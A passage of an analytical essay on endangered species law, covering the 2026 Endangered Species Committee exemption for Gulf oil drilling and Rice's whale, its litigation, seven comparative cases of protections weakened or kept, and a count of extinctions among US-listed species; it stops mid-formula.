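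That hearing never produced a ruling on the exemption itself, because the bureau withdrew the timber sales. Earthjustice's *Gulf Environmental Groups Sue Trump Administration* says a court overturned the owl exemption, which overstates the outcome. The judges never ruled on the groups' other objections. Logging in the region's federal forests fell sharply anyway, for reasons well beyond these 13 sales.

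Kranz adds that agencies or permit applicants started the process in three more cases between 1979 and 1986 but withdrew each time before the Committee decided. After 1992 the Committee did not meet for more than thirty years.

### Fifty-one whales in an oil field

Rice's whale lives only in the Gulf of Mexico. Biologists recognized it as a separate species in 2021. The government's most recent assessment, from 2022, put the population at 51, so one death removes about 2% of the species. Ships can strike the whales, and the air guns that companies use to search for oil interfere with the whales' navigation and communication. Nilsen (2026) reports in *Trump's 'God Squad' chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf* that a federal study found the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill killed about 17% of the whales.

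The same waters produce about two million barrels of oil a day, nearly 15% of US crude. At $70 a barrel, that is worth about $51 billion a year.

In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service reviewed the whole federal drilling program in the Gulf and concluded that it would jeopardize the whale, but set conditions under which drilling could continue. Environmental groups sued because they thought the conditions were too weak, and in August 2024 a federal judge in Maryland agreed. Noe, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision*, list the faults the judge found, which included underestimating the risk of oil spills and relying on population assumptions from before Deepwater Horizon. The judge struck down the review but delayed the ruling's effect, eventually until May 21, 2025, so that drilling would not lose its legal protection.

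The Fisheries Service issued a new review one day before the deadline. It again found that drilling could jeopardize Rice's whale unless companies took precautions, and it required measures to prevent ships from hitting the animals. The companies followed these measures and kept drilling, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The Gulf case differs from the three earlier ones because the government had identified a reasonable and prudent alternative and the industry was using it. The Committee can't grant an ordinary exemption where such an alternative exists, so an ordinary application would have failed on the first condition.

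Environmental groups sued again within hours of the new review, in the same Maryland court, arguing that the review still did too little for the whale. Louisiana also sued, and on January 23, 2026 a federal judge there ruled that parts of the review protected the whale too much, but left the review in force while the Service reconsidered. Three days later the Interior Department wrote to the Pentagon about the threat these lawsuits posed to oil production.

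### The Defense Secretary's finding

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, who also uses the title Secretary of War, made his finding on March 13, 2026. His reasons, set out in a letter and a 13-page memorandum (Department of War, 2026), concern court rulings rather than the whale. He argued that all drilling in the Gulf relies on the wildlife agencies' reviews, and that if a court struck one down, regulators could approve nothing new and existing approvals would be in doubt. The regulators handle about 6,000 applications a year and could not review them one by one.

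The memorandum then describes what would follow if Gulf production stopped. Government forecasters expected the international oil price to run 19–24% above its baseline in 2027, and gasoline 16–21% above. Seven Gulf refineries supply fuel for 85 military bases. Russia and Iran would earn more from their own oil. Canada and Mexico could supply only about 125,000 extra barrels a day, and the national reserve about 625,000. (The memorandum gives the combined total as 625,000 and calls it less than a third of the lost production. The two figures add up to 750,000, which is more than a third.)

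Hegseth named two further threats and treated each as sufficient by itself. One was that court rulings short of a shutdown would take up officials' time and lead to tighter rules. The other was that uncertainty over lawsuits was already discouraging investment. He wrote that he did not have to wait for any of these harms to occur, and that the exemption would not materially increase the risk to protected species because the drilling program's existing precautions would continue.

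Critics deny that the Act was holding back any oil. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, says in *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections* that the government had denied no permit and rejected no development plan in the Gulf because of the Act. Andrew Bowman of Defenders of Wildlife told the Associated Press that the Act had "not slowed an iota of oil". The Common Dreams opinion article *Trump and Hegseth* adds that, in the week of the vote, the Interior Department announced that offshore oil production had reached a record in 2025.

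The record figure is fair evidence against the claim that lawsuits were discouraging production, though investment decisions take years to affect output. The evidence for that claim was also thin. *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, points out that Hegseth supported it with one trade press article and one company's statement in a lawsuit.

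The shutdown argument is stronger, because a judge had struck down the previous review. But the judge had also twice made sure that drilling could continue, and no gap occurred. The government based its forecast on a long disruption, and according to a footnote to the memorandum, a short one would raise prices less.

The economic cost of protecting the whale depends heavily on how likely a shutdown was. A three-month halt to all production would delay 180 million barrels. If the chance of a court ordering one was 1% a year, the expected delay would be 1.8 million barrels a year, slightly less than one day's output. At 10%, it would be nine days' output. Most of the delayed oil would stay in the ground for later. A defense planner could object that averages are the wrong measure for a wartime fuel supply, and that a sudden halt could damage wells and pipelines. These concerns justify some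 protection against a shutdown, but Congress or the court could also have provided it by guaranteeing time to correct a faulty review, as the Maryland judge did.

*Judicial Review of the Hegseth Gambit*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, offers a less flattering explanation, suggesting that the current protections were badly inadequate and that the government expected to lose in court. This suspicion is reasonable because the Maryland case was well advanced and was before the court that had rejected the previous review. It is also consistent with everything Hegseth wrote, since he gave the risk of losing as his reason for acting.

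### The vote and what it covered

The Committee met on March 31, 2026, eighteen days after Hegseth's letter. A court had refused a request from the Center for Biological Diversity (2026) to stop the meeting. All six federal members voted for the exemption, and no state representative signed the order.

Brown (2026) notes in *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling* that the average US gasoline price passed $4 a gallon that day for the first time since 2022. The country was at war with Iran, which was trying to block shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Hegseth stressed the war at the meeting, but only one paragraph of his written findings is about it.

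The order, published in the Federal Register as *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), exempts the drilling agencies from consultation and from the ban on jeopardizing species, and lifts the ban on take for the covered activities. It applies to all existing leases and to new ones through 2029. The government expects a lease to last up to 40 years, so the exemption could still be in force in the late 2060s.

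Each earlier request concerned one species, but Earthjustice counts at least 20 listed species that the Gulf exemption could affect, including sperm whales and several sea turtles. The review had found jeopardy only for Rice's whale, but Brian Segee of the Center for Biological Diversity told NPR that the exemption covers the others too.

Lawyers disagree about how much protection the whale still has. The Committee wrote that the drilling program already included "robust avoidance or minimization measures" and that these must continue. Noe and colleagues, who advise oil companies at the law firm Holland & Knight, told their clients that the whale measures would no longer be enforceable under the Act. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program considers it unclear whether or how anyone could enforce them.

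The order is unclear about which measures it preserves. The Congressional Research Service reads it as keeping the precautions that the drilling agencies had adopted before the wildlife review. On that reading, the order leaves out the measures that the Fisheries Service added when it concluded that the program as submitted, with those precautions, could jeopardize the whale. Other passages in the order refer more broadly to measures described in the 2025 review, which would support a wider reading.

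The Marine Mammal Protection Act still applies. It restricts harm to whales whether or not they are endangered, and no committee can waive it wholesale. Noe and colleagues warn that companies that drop their precautions could face enforcement or lawsuits under it.

### In the courts

The exemption's first effect in court came on June 25, 2026, when the Maryland judge dismissed the environmental groups' lawsuit over whether the 2025 review protected the whale well enough. The judge found the case moot because the review no longer had any legal force. The government will not have to show that its measures for the whale were adequate, at least while the exemption stands.

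Environmental groups had meanwhile filed three lawsuits in Washington against the exemption itself. They argued that Hegseth's finding was arbitrary, that the Committee had skipped the required procedures, and that it should have imposed measures to limit the harm. In June the Justice Department (2026) replied that the groups had sued in the wrong court, because Congress had reserved challenges to the Committee's exemptions for the courts of appeals.

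The district court in Washington agreed. It dismissed one lawsuit on November 16 and the other two on November 20 and 23. RTTNews' *Court Dismisses Challenge To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling* (2026) summarizes the reasoning in the first ruling. The court held that Congress had created only one type of exemption and had "funneled challenges to those exemptions" to the appeals courts. The dismissal also covered the challenge to Hegseth's finding.

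The government has relied on treating the Gulf exemption as different from an ordinary one in the tests the Committee had to apply, but the same in which court could review it. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a clause that overrides the Act's other provisions could remove the tests without changing the form of the exemption. Together, they let the Committee grant an exemption without a hearing and send every challenge to a court that reviews the government's written record.

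No environmental group is a party to the one remaining case. An oil producer and an energy trade group had also asked appeals courts to review the exemption, as Bloomberg Law's *W&T Offshore, Energy Group Seek Review of ‘God Squad’ Exemption* (2026) reports. They filed on April 13, ten days after the government published the order. When petitions are filed in several courts, the rules for choosing one court favour petitions that reach the agency within ten days. The competing petitions ended up in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Conservation groups asked the panel that assigns such cases to reconsider, and it refused.

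According to Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026), the environmental groups then withdrew their own petitions. The court refused to let the Center for Biological Diversity join the case but admitted the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby. On January 6, 2027, the judges will hear arguments about whether the Committee can require measures to protect species as a condition of an exemption.

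The oil interests are contesting the only part of the order that helps the whale. If they win, the remaining precautions could lose whatever force the order gave them, while a loss would make the Committee's power to attach conditions clearer. Neither outcome would decide whether the exemption itself was lawful.

The environmental groups had 60 days, until the second half of January 2027, to appeal the Washington dismissals. By early December 2026, no court had ruled on whether Hegseth's finding was reasonable or on whether Section 7(j) lets the Committee skip the ordinary procedure. RTTNews (2026) reported after the last dismissal that the exemption remained in effect.

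### What can be learned from four votes

The Committee has voted only four times in 47 years, mostly because few projects reach it. Agencies usually resolve conflicts between projects and species protections during consultation, so the low number of votes is not good evidence that the law is strong.

In the three ordinary cases, the members also never had to choose between a species and a very profitable project with no workable alternative, which is where the ordinary test would matter most. The Tellico dam lost money. At Grayrocks, the power companies could protect the cranes for a tiny share of their budget. The Oregon exemption covered 1,700 acres and collapsed before anyone cut the trees. The Gulf case involved by far the largest sums, but the Committee did not apply the test there.

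In 2025, Section 7(j) had been available for all of those 47 years, and no Defense Secretary had ever used it. That record offered defenders of the Act less reassurance than it might seem to. If the chance of a national-security exemption had been 6% every year, or about one every seventeen years, there would have been about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in 47 years.

A comparison with 2022 partly tests whether cost explains the 2026 decision. Gasoline also passed $4 a gallon in 2022, and the 2020 review, which included a jeopardy finding for the same whale, was in force. The Biden administration did not use Section 7(j). Its agencies reopened consultation on Gulf drilling in October 2022 and agreed to extra measures for the whale while the first lawsuit was pending. Unlike in 2026, the United States was not at war with Iran, and no court had yet struck down a Gulf review. Still,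 prices were high both times, and one administration added protections while the next removed them, which suggests that a government's preferences matter at least as much as the price of oil.

The Congressional Research Service has raised the possibility that officials could use Section 7(j) beyond oil, for water projects if they treated water supply as a security concern, or for fishing, which a 2025 executive order on American seafood might let them treat the same way. Congress has never defined "national security" for this purpose, and the Committee has no power to question the Defense Secretary's use of the term.

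## Seven cases of laws rewritten or commitments kept

The Endangered Species Committee can exempt one project or program at a time. A government that finds protection too costly in general has to change the law or how its officials interpret it. Governments did this in four of the seven cases below, and in the other three a commitment held, at least in part. The questions for each case are what the protection cost, who paid, who could change it, what happened, and what the species or place lost.

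These well-known cases ended differently, so they can suggest why some protections last and others don't, but they cannot show how often either happens.

### United States, 2026: what counts as harm

The Endangered Species Act uses ten verbs to define "take." One of them is "harm," which Congress never defined. The Fish and Wildlife Service defined it by regulation in 1975 and narrowed the definition in 1981. Under the 1981 definition, destroying habitat counted as harm if it actually killed or injured animals by seriously disrupting their breeding, feeding or sheltering.

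Logging companies, small landowners and families who depended on timber jobs challenged that definition. They came from the Pacific Northwest, where protections for the northern spotted owl restricted logging, and from the Southeast, where protections for the red-cockaded woodpecker did. The Supreme Court ruled against them 6–3 in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995). Stevenson (2026), in *Trump admin narrows Endangered Species Act protections*, describes the two grounds for the ruling. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the ordinary meaning of "harm" covers habitat damage that actually injures or kills animals. The court also applied Chevron deference, a doctrine that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

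Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that the other nine verbs, such as hunt, shoot and trap, all describe something a person does deliberately to a particular animal, so "harm" should mean the same kind of act. He also pointed out that Congress had dealt with habitat elsewhere in the Act, by barring federal agencies from destroying critical habitat and by letting the government buy land.

In 2024 the Supreme Court abandoned Chevron deference in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* and told judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves. The wildlife agencies based their 2026 rule on that decision. The Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026) gives the agencies' reasoning. They argued that *Sweet Home* had held only that the old definition was a permissible reading. They now consider Scalia's reading the best one and the old definition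 therefore unlawful. *Loper Bright* left earlier rulings based on Chevron in place, but the agencies think this protects a regulation from new lawsuits without requiring them to keep it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had written in 1995 that nothing in the *Sweet Home* ruling stopped the agency from narrowing its definition later.

Opponents reply that Stevens relied on the text, purpose and history of the Act as well as on deference. They also argue that the permits for incidental take, which Congress created in 1982, would have little use if only deliberate acts counted as take. The agencies answer that a crew fishing for an unprotected salmon may unavoidably catch a protected one. Permits would still be useful in such cases, but their use would be much narrower than it has been for forty years.

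The end of deference could also hurt the government, because a judge no longer has to accept the agencies' new reading and may decide that Stevens's reading was better.

The rule took effect on September 14, 2026. That day both agencies sent their staff memos, which Mondaq's *NMFS Issues “Harm” Recission Guidance* describes as identical, telling them to apply Scalia's test to take as a whole. Under the Fish and Wildlife Service's memo, according to KUNC's *Trump administration seeks to make only intentional killing of endangered animals illegal* (2026), accidentally hitting a whale with a ship is not a take, because nobody steered the ship at the whale. Cutting down a tree full of roosting bats is not a take either, unless the purpose is to kill or capture the bats. National Law Review's *Repeal of the “Harm” Definition and New Service Memos* adds that noise or light that seriously disrupts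 animals may no longer count as harassment.

The memo goes further than the government's public account of the rule. In July the Interior Department said that actions that directly injure or kill listed wildlife would remain illegal. Flathead Beacon's *Federal Memo Would Exempt Accidental Killings from Endangered Species Act* (2026) reports that when asked how this fitted with the memo, the department referred to its July statement.

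The agencies estimated that the rule would save $361.3 million or $521.0 million a year, depending on the discount rate, by reducing planning, negotiation and restoration under habitat conservation plans. That is $1.06 to $1.53 a year for each of about 340 million Americans, but the cost fell mostly on a much smaller group of landowners, builders and loggers. Fortozo (2026) reports in *DOJ defends rule rescinding ‘harm’ definition* that ranchers also complained that the definition burdened routine work such as grazing and repairs.

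The estimate covers only the savings. The agencies did not estimate the losses to species because they judged the data too poor. They accepted that maintaining habitat usually costs less than restoring it, and Dan Reinking, whose center in Oklahoma breeds Attwater's prairie chickens, told KMUW much the same. Later costs of rescuing species may therefore offset some of the savings.

Some businesses had also come to depend on the protection. Commenters told the agencies that investors had spent about $483 million on habitat that developers would pay for as compensation, and that the proposal had frozen another $300 million. The agencies called this income "regulatory rents" and gave it little or no weight.

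The agencies could make the change without a vote in Congress. They proposed it in April 2025, received about 358,000 comments in a 30-day comment period and held no public hearings. They skipped an environmental impact study, arguing that the law left them no choice. Their case doesn't depend on the cost of protection having risen, and they offered no evidence that it had. The changes since 1995 were in legal doctrine and the party in power.

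A week after the harm rule, the Fish and Wildlife Service published its rules on critical habitat and threatened species. The critical habitat rule requires the Service to leave out an area when the economic case for doing so is stronger than the case for including it. It also tells the Service to give weight to information from people with expertise or firsthand knowledge unless other evidence rebuts it. The company that wants to build in an area will often have the firsthand knowledge of the cost. In a complaint for several conservation groups, Earthjustice calls this an "effective veto" for industry. That seems too strong, because the Service still does the weighing and still cannot exclude an area if doing so would cause a species to go extinct, but the rule does make exclusions easier to win.

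Species lose the most protection where no federal agency is involved. Federal agencies must still avoid jeopardizing listed species and destroying critical habitat. Elsewhere, new permits will no longer include conditions about habitat, and many projects may not need a permit at all. Existing permits remain valid, although the agencies noted that some holders might give theirs up to avoid the expense. In 2025 the railway company BNSF obtained a permit for nearly 200 miles of track through grizzly bear country after preparing a conservation plan. Chris Servheen, who ran the federal grizzly recovery program for 35 years, told the Flathead Beacon that the new reading would leave many bears dead or injured. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effects.

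Mondaq lists seven lawsuits against the rule, three in California, three in Washington State and one in South Carolina. The plaintiffs include conservation groups, Native American tribes and a coalition of 21 state attorneys general. One of the Washington suits now also challenges the new reading of "take". On October 7 the Justice Department asked the courts in California and South Carolina to decide four of the cases without a trial. No ruling had been reported by late November.

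Republican officials rolled back parts of the Act during Trump's first term, and the Biden administration reversed those changes, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rolls back a key protection for imperiled wildlife* (2026). A reversal may be harder this time, because if the Supreme Court adopts Scalia's reading as the best one, later administrations could not restore the old definition by regulation and would need Congress to do it.

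### Ontario, 2025: a new law in seven weeks

Ontario had one of the strictest species laws in North America. Under its Endangered Species Act of 2007, a committee of scientists decided which species qualified, and the province then had to list them. Listing automatically protected the species and their habitat.

The law had weakened in practice long before the province replaced it. Starting in 2013, regulations exempted many industries from needing individual permits, and a 2019 amendment let some developers pay into a fund instead of offsetting the damage themselves. In 2021 the province's Auditor General reported that the ministry had never refused an application to harm a protected species.

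Ontario's government introduced a bill in April 2025 that rewrote the 2007 Endangered Species Act and created its replacement, the Species Conservation Act. The legislature passed it seven weeks later, in June. Ministers argued that the province had to build faster because of American tariffs, and they wanted to open the Ring of Fire, a remote mineral deposit in the north. Mining and construction companies stood to gain most, since the old law delayed their projects and raised their costs.

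The cabinet can now decline to list a species that the scientists recommend. The province no longer has to prepare recovery strategies, and companies can start most work once they register online, without waiting for a permit. The new definition of an animal's habitat covers a den, nest or similar place and the area immediately around it. This is reasonable for a fox, but it excludes most of the hundreds or thousands of square kilometres of forest that a woodland caribou uses.

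The governing party held a majority of seats, so it needed no other party's support. Federal law still covers migratory birds, fish and species on federal land. The effect on wildlife will take years to appear, particularly for long-lived animals. It is also hard to say how much the old rule protected, because it had never blocked an application, but its permits did carry conditions that made projects less damaging.

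### The European Union, 2025: a recovered wolf

People had exterminated wolves across most of western Europe by the early twentieth century. The EU's Habitats Directive of 1992 gave wolves strict protection in most member states. Officials could permit killing a wolf only as an exception, for example to prevent serious damage to livestock when nothing else would work.

Wolves returned on their own. The European Commission estimated that the EU had about 20,300 in 2023, up from about 11,200 in 2012. The cost of protecting them rose as their numbers grew. According to the Commission, wolves kill at least 65,500 farm animals a year in the EU, mostly sheep and goats. The sheep killed each year are about 0.065% of the EU's sheep, a trivial loss for the industry, but wolves may kill a dozen in one flock overnight. Farmers also pay for fences and guard dogs, and compensation schemes do not always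 cover the whole loss.

The Bern Convention, a European wildlife treaty, also strictly protected the wolf, and two-thirds of the treaty's members had to agree to change the wolf's status. They rejected a Swiss proposal to change it in 2022, with the EU voting against. In December 2024 the EU proposed the change, and the members approved it. The European Parliament then voted 371 to 162 to amend the directive, and the new rule took effect in July 2025.

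Member states may now allow wolf hunting, provided the population stays in, or returns to, what the directive calls favourable conservation status. They may also keep strict protection. The Large Carnivore Initiative for Europe, a group of specialists, called the change premature because wolves had not reached favourable status in many regions.

Whether this was a retreat is a matter of judgment. A protection meant to save a species from disappearing has achieved its purpose once there are 20,000 animals, and the US government also takes recovered species off its list. But the timing followed farmers' complaints more closely than any biological threshold. Of the seven cases, this is the clearest example of a rise in cost, which happened because the protection had worked. The wolf's recovery also makes a mistake less dangerous, since 20,000 wolves can survive some years of bad policy that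 would have wiped out a few hundred.

### Oman, 2007: a sanctuary for the oryx

Hunters killed the last wild Arabian oryx, a white desert antelope, in 1972. Zoos and private collections had kept some alive, and in 1982 Oman released a small herd in its central desert. UNESCO added the 27,500-square-kilometre reserve to the World Heritage List in 1994, and by 1996 the herd had grown to about 450.

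In 1996 poachers began capturing oryx, especially females, to sell to private collectors. By 2007 about 65 were left, including only about four breeding pairs. That year the government cut the reserve by about 90%, to roughly 2,800 square kilometres, so that companies could look for oil and gas. The World Heritage Committee then removed the reserve from its list, the first time it had removed any site.

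The state owned the oil rights, so it bore the opportunity cost of protecting the reserve, and it could change the reserve by royal decree. No legislature or court stood in the way. The World Heritage Committee's only penalty was to take away the site's listing. The government expected oil revenue and evidently considered that loss worth bearing.

Oil did not cause the herd's collapse, because the poaching came first. Once most of the oryx had gone, there was less reason to defend the reserve. This matches the pattern in the Brazilian state of Rondônia, where governments tended to abolish reserves that had already failed.

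The oryx did better than the sanctuary. Oman kept a fenced herd that has since grown to several hundred, and Saudi Arabia, Israel and the United Arab Emirates have released oryx of their own, so one government's decision could not wipe out the species. In 2011 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the oryx from "endangered" to the less serious category of "vulnerable".

### The Pacific Northwest: old forests and the spotted owl

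Protection of the northern spotted owl is probably the best example of a government keeping a costly commitment. During the 1980s, loggers cut more than four billion board feet a year from federal forests in the owl's range, much of it from old forest, where the owl nests. (A board foot is a piece of wood one foot square and one inch thick.)

Environmental groups sued, and in 1991 William Dwyer, a federal judge in Seattle, stopped most new timber sales in the owl's habitat on national forests. He ruled that the Forest Service had broken a law requiring it to keep native wildlife populations viable. In 1994 the Clinton administration adopted the Northwest Forest Plan, which turned this emergency halt into a policy for about 24 million acres in Washington, Oregon and California. The plan put most of the land off limits to ordinary logging and projected sales of about one billion board feet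 a year. Actual sales were usually well below that.

Forecasts at the time ranged from a few thousand lost jobs to more than 100,000. In *Labor Market Impacts of Land Protection* (2021), the economists Ann Ferris and Eyal Frank compared timber employment in the affected area with employment elsewhere and estimated that protecting the owl eliminated roughly 16,000 to 32,000 timber jobs. The comparison matters because mills had been replacing workers with machines for years, so not every lost job was due to the owl's protection. Still, whole towns depended on a single mill, and the counties around them lost the share of federal timber income that paid for schools and roads.

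Several things may explain why the plan survived. Builders could buy timber from the American South and Canada. Companies that owned forests in the Northwest gained because the fall in federal logging raised the price of their logs. The federal government offered $1.2 billion over five years to help the region adjust, and from 2000 it compensated counties for lost timber income. The people who still lost the most were concentrated in a few rural districts.

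Opponents won some concessions. The 1992 exemption covered a small group of timber sales, and a 1995 budget law suspended environmental rules for some logging until the end of 1996. In January 2021 the first Trump administration removed about 3.4 million acres from the owl's critical habitat, and the Biden administration restored nearly all of it later that year. In 2024 the Forest Service proposed amendments to the plan that would allow more cutting.

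The owl still kept declining. *Range-wide declines of northern spotted owl populations in the Pacific Northwest* (Franklin et al., 2021) combined surveys from 11 study areas. Populations fell by 2% to 9% a year from 1995 to 2018, and in seven areas they fell to 35% or less of their 1995 size. The main cause now is the barred owl, a larger relative from eastern North America that drives spotted owls out of their territories. Wildfires have also destroyed some old forest.

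In 2024 the Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years. Keeping the spotted owl alive now requires this expense, which nobody foresaw when loggers stopped cutting most of the forest 30 years earlier. The spotted owl also depends partly on private land, where the 2026 harm rule applies. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Seeks to Protect America’s Wildlife From Trump Administration* (2026) lists the owl among the animals at risk.

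### The whaling moratorium since 1986

Whalers killed well over 60,000 whales a year in the early 1960s. The International Whaling Commission, the treaty body that sets catch limits, failed for decades to set them low enough. In 1982 its members voted to ban commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season, and the ban is still in force.

Commercial whalers now kill a tiny fraction of the whales they once did. Japan and Norway together kill fewer than a thousand in a typical year, and Iceland kills some in certain years. Several populations have recovered strongly. Humpback whales in the western South Atlantic had fallen to a few hundred in the 1950s and now number about 25,000.

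The international whaling treaty exempts any member that objects to a decision in time. Norway objected to the ban on commercial whaling, so it was never bound by it, and it resumed commercial hunting of minke whales in 1993. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to cut Japan's fishing rights in American waters. It then hunted several hundred whales a year under permits for scientific research, which the treaty allows, and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic program did not qualify as research. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

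When Japan left the International Whaling Commission, its whaling fleet also left the Antarctic, where it had done most of its hunting. Japan now catches fewer whales than it did under its research permits in the mid-2000s, although its departure is often taken as a sign that the commercial whaling ban failed.

Ending the International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling requires three-quarters of the votes. Japan recruited allies for years, and in 2006 the Commission declared by 33 votes to 32 that the moratorium was no longer necessary. That was far short of three-quarters, so the moratorium stayed in force.

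It is much less clear that the moratorium withstood rising costs. Vegetable oils and petroleum had replaced whale oil before 1982, and most whaling countries had already stopped whaling because too few whales were left to make it profitable. The Japanese ate more than 200,000 tonnes of whale meat a year in the early 1960s and now eat a few thousand, and their government has subsidized the hunt. Most of the governments that voted for the ban gave up nothing, and the two most determined whaling nations found ways around it.

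Living in the open ocean also helped the whales. No country owns it, so their habitat cannot become valuable farmland. Only the value of the whales themselves matters, as in Clark's model, and that value fell.

### Ecuador: a vote to leave oil in the ground

Yasuní National Park, in the Ecuadorian Amazon, has one of the most diverse collections of trees, insects and amphibians on earth. The Tagaeri and Taromenane, two indigenous groups who avoid contact with outsiders, live in and around it. An oil field that the government calls Block 43 lies under the park's northeastern corner.

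In 2007, President Rafael Correa of Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park in the ground if other countries paid $3.6 billion, about half its expected value. By 2013 they had paid about $13 million, and Correa abandoned the plan. Drilling began in 2016. Harstad's model of a conservation market would predict a similar outcome, because each buyer does better by waiting for others to pay.

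A citizens' group called Yasunidos had meanwhile collected signatures for a referendum. Electoral officials rejected many of the signatures, and the dispute lasted nearly ten years, until the Constitutional Court allowed the vote. In August 2023 about 59% of voters chose to leave the oil in the ground, one of the few times an electorate has voted to close a working oil field. The field produced about 55,000 barrels a day, more than a tenth of the country's output. The government put the lost revenue at about $1.2 billion a year, a heavy cost for a country with a large public debt.

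But in Orellana, the province that contains the field, a narrow majority voted to keep drilling. Some residents work for the oil companies, and oil money pays for local services.

The court gave the government a year to stop production. In August 2024, days before the deadline, the state oil company closed the first of 247 wells, and the government said closing the rest would take until the end of 2029. By the second anniversary of the vote, the company had closed about ten wells, and the field still produced more than 40,000 barrels a day. At ten wells a year, closing them all would take about 25 years, and much of the oil would be extracted by then.

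In 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against countries in the region, ruled for the Tagaeri and Taromenane and ordered Ecuador to carry out the result of the vote. The commitment has held in that no government has repealed it, and under the Constitutional Court's ruling only another popular vote can do so. That doesn't mean it is being obeyed, and the forest has so far gained little except a stop to new drilling in the block.

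### What separates the two groups

Four explanations are common for why some protections hold, and none fits all seven cases.

| Case | Courts | Who paid for the protection | Value of the competing use | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US harm rule | Seven suits undecided | Landowners, builders, loggers | No clear change | None |
| Ontario | None blocked the new law | Mining and building firms | Rising | None |
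| EU wolf | Enforced the old rule until legislators changed it | Livestock farmers | Losses grew with the wolves | None |
| Oman oryx | None | The state | Rising | Loss of World Heritage status |
| Spotted owl | Halted timber sales | Loggers, mills, rural counties | High, with other sources of timber | None |
| Whaling | Ruled against Japan's Antarctic hunt | Small whaling industries | Falling for decades | US threat to fishing rights |
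| Yasuní | Allowed the vote, then ordered compliance | The state, oil workers, local towns | No clear fall | Regional human rights court |

Independent courts were present in all three cases where protections held and absent in Oman. But judges can only enforce existing law, and Ontario's legislature passed a new one. Congress did the same when it overrode the Tellico Dam ruling. Courts are more useful against officials who go beyond the law. On November 16, 2026, a federal judge in Hawaii threw out the wildlife review for a sale of deep-sea mining leases off American Samoa. Nossaman's *Court Rejects Narrow “Agency Action” Definition Under The ESA* (2026) explains that officials had studied only the early surveys, not the mining that might follow. The ruling came two months after the harm rule took effect and relied on a part of the Act that the rule doesn't change.

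Economists often expect small groups with a lot at stake to beat a large public with little at stake. The farmers, builders and mining companies fit this well. Oregon's loggers do not, since they were defeated even though they lost far more per person than Ontario's developers did under the old law. The loggers' opponents were organized too, and the private timber owners who might have been allies were earning more. The losers' ties to others in their industry seem to have mattered, as well as how much they lost.

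The falling value of whaling best explains the whaling ban, so the ban is weak evidence about how protections hold up under economic pressure. The owl and Yasuní cases are more informative. The government kept the owl's forests closed while their timber was valuable, although other timber was easy to buy. Ecuador could not easily replace its oil revenue, and its compliance has been the slowest.

Outside pressure worked on Japan because the United States controlled something Japan wanted. UNESCO could only withdraw a listing, and Correa's foreign donors never paid most of the money they had promised.

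The number of people who must agree to a change may matter more than any of these. A decree was enough in Oman, a single legislative majority in Ontario and a regulation in the United States, while lifting the whaling ban takes three-quarters of the votes and reversing the Yasuní decision takes another referendum. The wolf fits this pattern less well, because the change passed even though the Bern Convention required a two-thirds majority. But the EU votes there on behalf of its 27 member states, which make up more than half of the treaty's members, so once it had changed its position it needed only a handful of other votes.

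## Extinctions among species that were legally protected

A protected species can die out without anyone changing the law that protects it. Judging whether protections last therefore requires knowing which protected species have died out and why, as well as how the laws have changed.

### The American count

Greenwald, Suckling and two colleagues at the Center for Biological Diversity, which petitions and sues for many listings, compiled the most complete U.S. count of extinctions among listed species in *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (2019). They examined 1,747 species, subspecies and distinct populations that the government had listed at some point, excluding those listed by mistake. They counted a species as lost if nobody had seen it for at least ten years, surveyors had searched its habitat, and a serious threat was present. They classified it as extinct if the searches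 made its survival very unlikely, and as possibly extinct if the searches were too limited to tell.

| Last seen | Extinct | Possibly extinct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the government listed it | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| After the government listed it | 4 | 22 | 26 |
| All | 23 | 74 | 97 |

By then 39 listed species had recovered well enough to leave the list, 23 of them in the previous ten years.

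The 71 species in the top row had last been seen an average of 24 years before the government listed them. Greenwald and colleagues excluded them when judging the Act because it could not have saved species that were already gone. A reviewer of the paper objected that a species last seen a year or two before listing might still have been alive when protection began. The researchers replied in the published version that biologists had searched for all 71 before and after listing.

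Of the 97 losses, 64 were in Hawaii and other Pacific islands and 18 were in the southeastern states, where most were freshwater species. Forty of the 97 were mollusks, mainly Hawaiian tree snails and southeastern mussels. Introduced predators and diseases kill many island species whether or not the land they live on becomes more valuable.

The 26 species seen after listing matter most for judging the law. Greenwald and colleagues found population estimates for 19 of them at the time of listing. Thirteen had fewer than 100 individuals, and eight of those had fewer than ten. Estimates for two Hawaiian birds ran into the hundreds, but observers had extrapolated them from sightings of single birds. The other four species had between 100 and 3,000 individuals, and Greenwald and colleagues call them true conservation failures: the dusky seaside sparrow, the Morro Bay kangaroo rat, a Hawaiian plant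 called pamakani, and Curtis' pearlymussel. Of these, the sparrow comes closest to an extinction caused by competing land use. It lived in Florida marshes around Cape Canaveral. Managers had flooded some of the marshes to control mosquitoes, and landowners had drained others.

### Estimating the extinctions that the Act prevented

Greenwald and colleagues also estimated that the Act had prevented about 291 extinctions in 45 years. Their formula is

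expected extinctions = number of species × chance of extinction in 100 years × share of a century under protection.

They took the chance of extinction without the Act to be 67% over a century, a figure that earlier researchers had used for species that the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) classes as endangered. Listed species had been under protection for 25 years on average, so the share of a century is 0.25. With all 1,747 species, the formula gives

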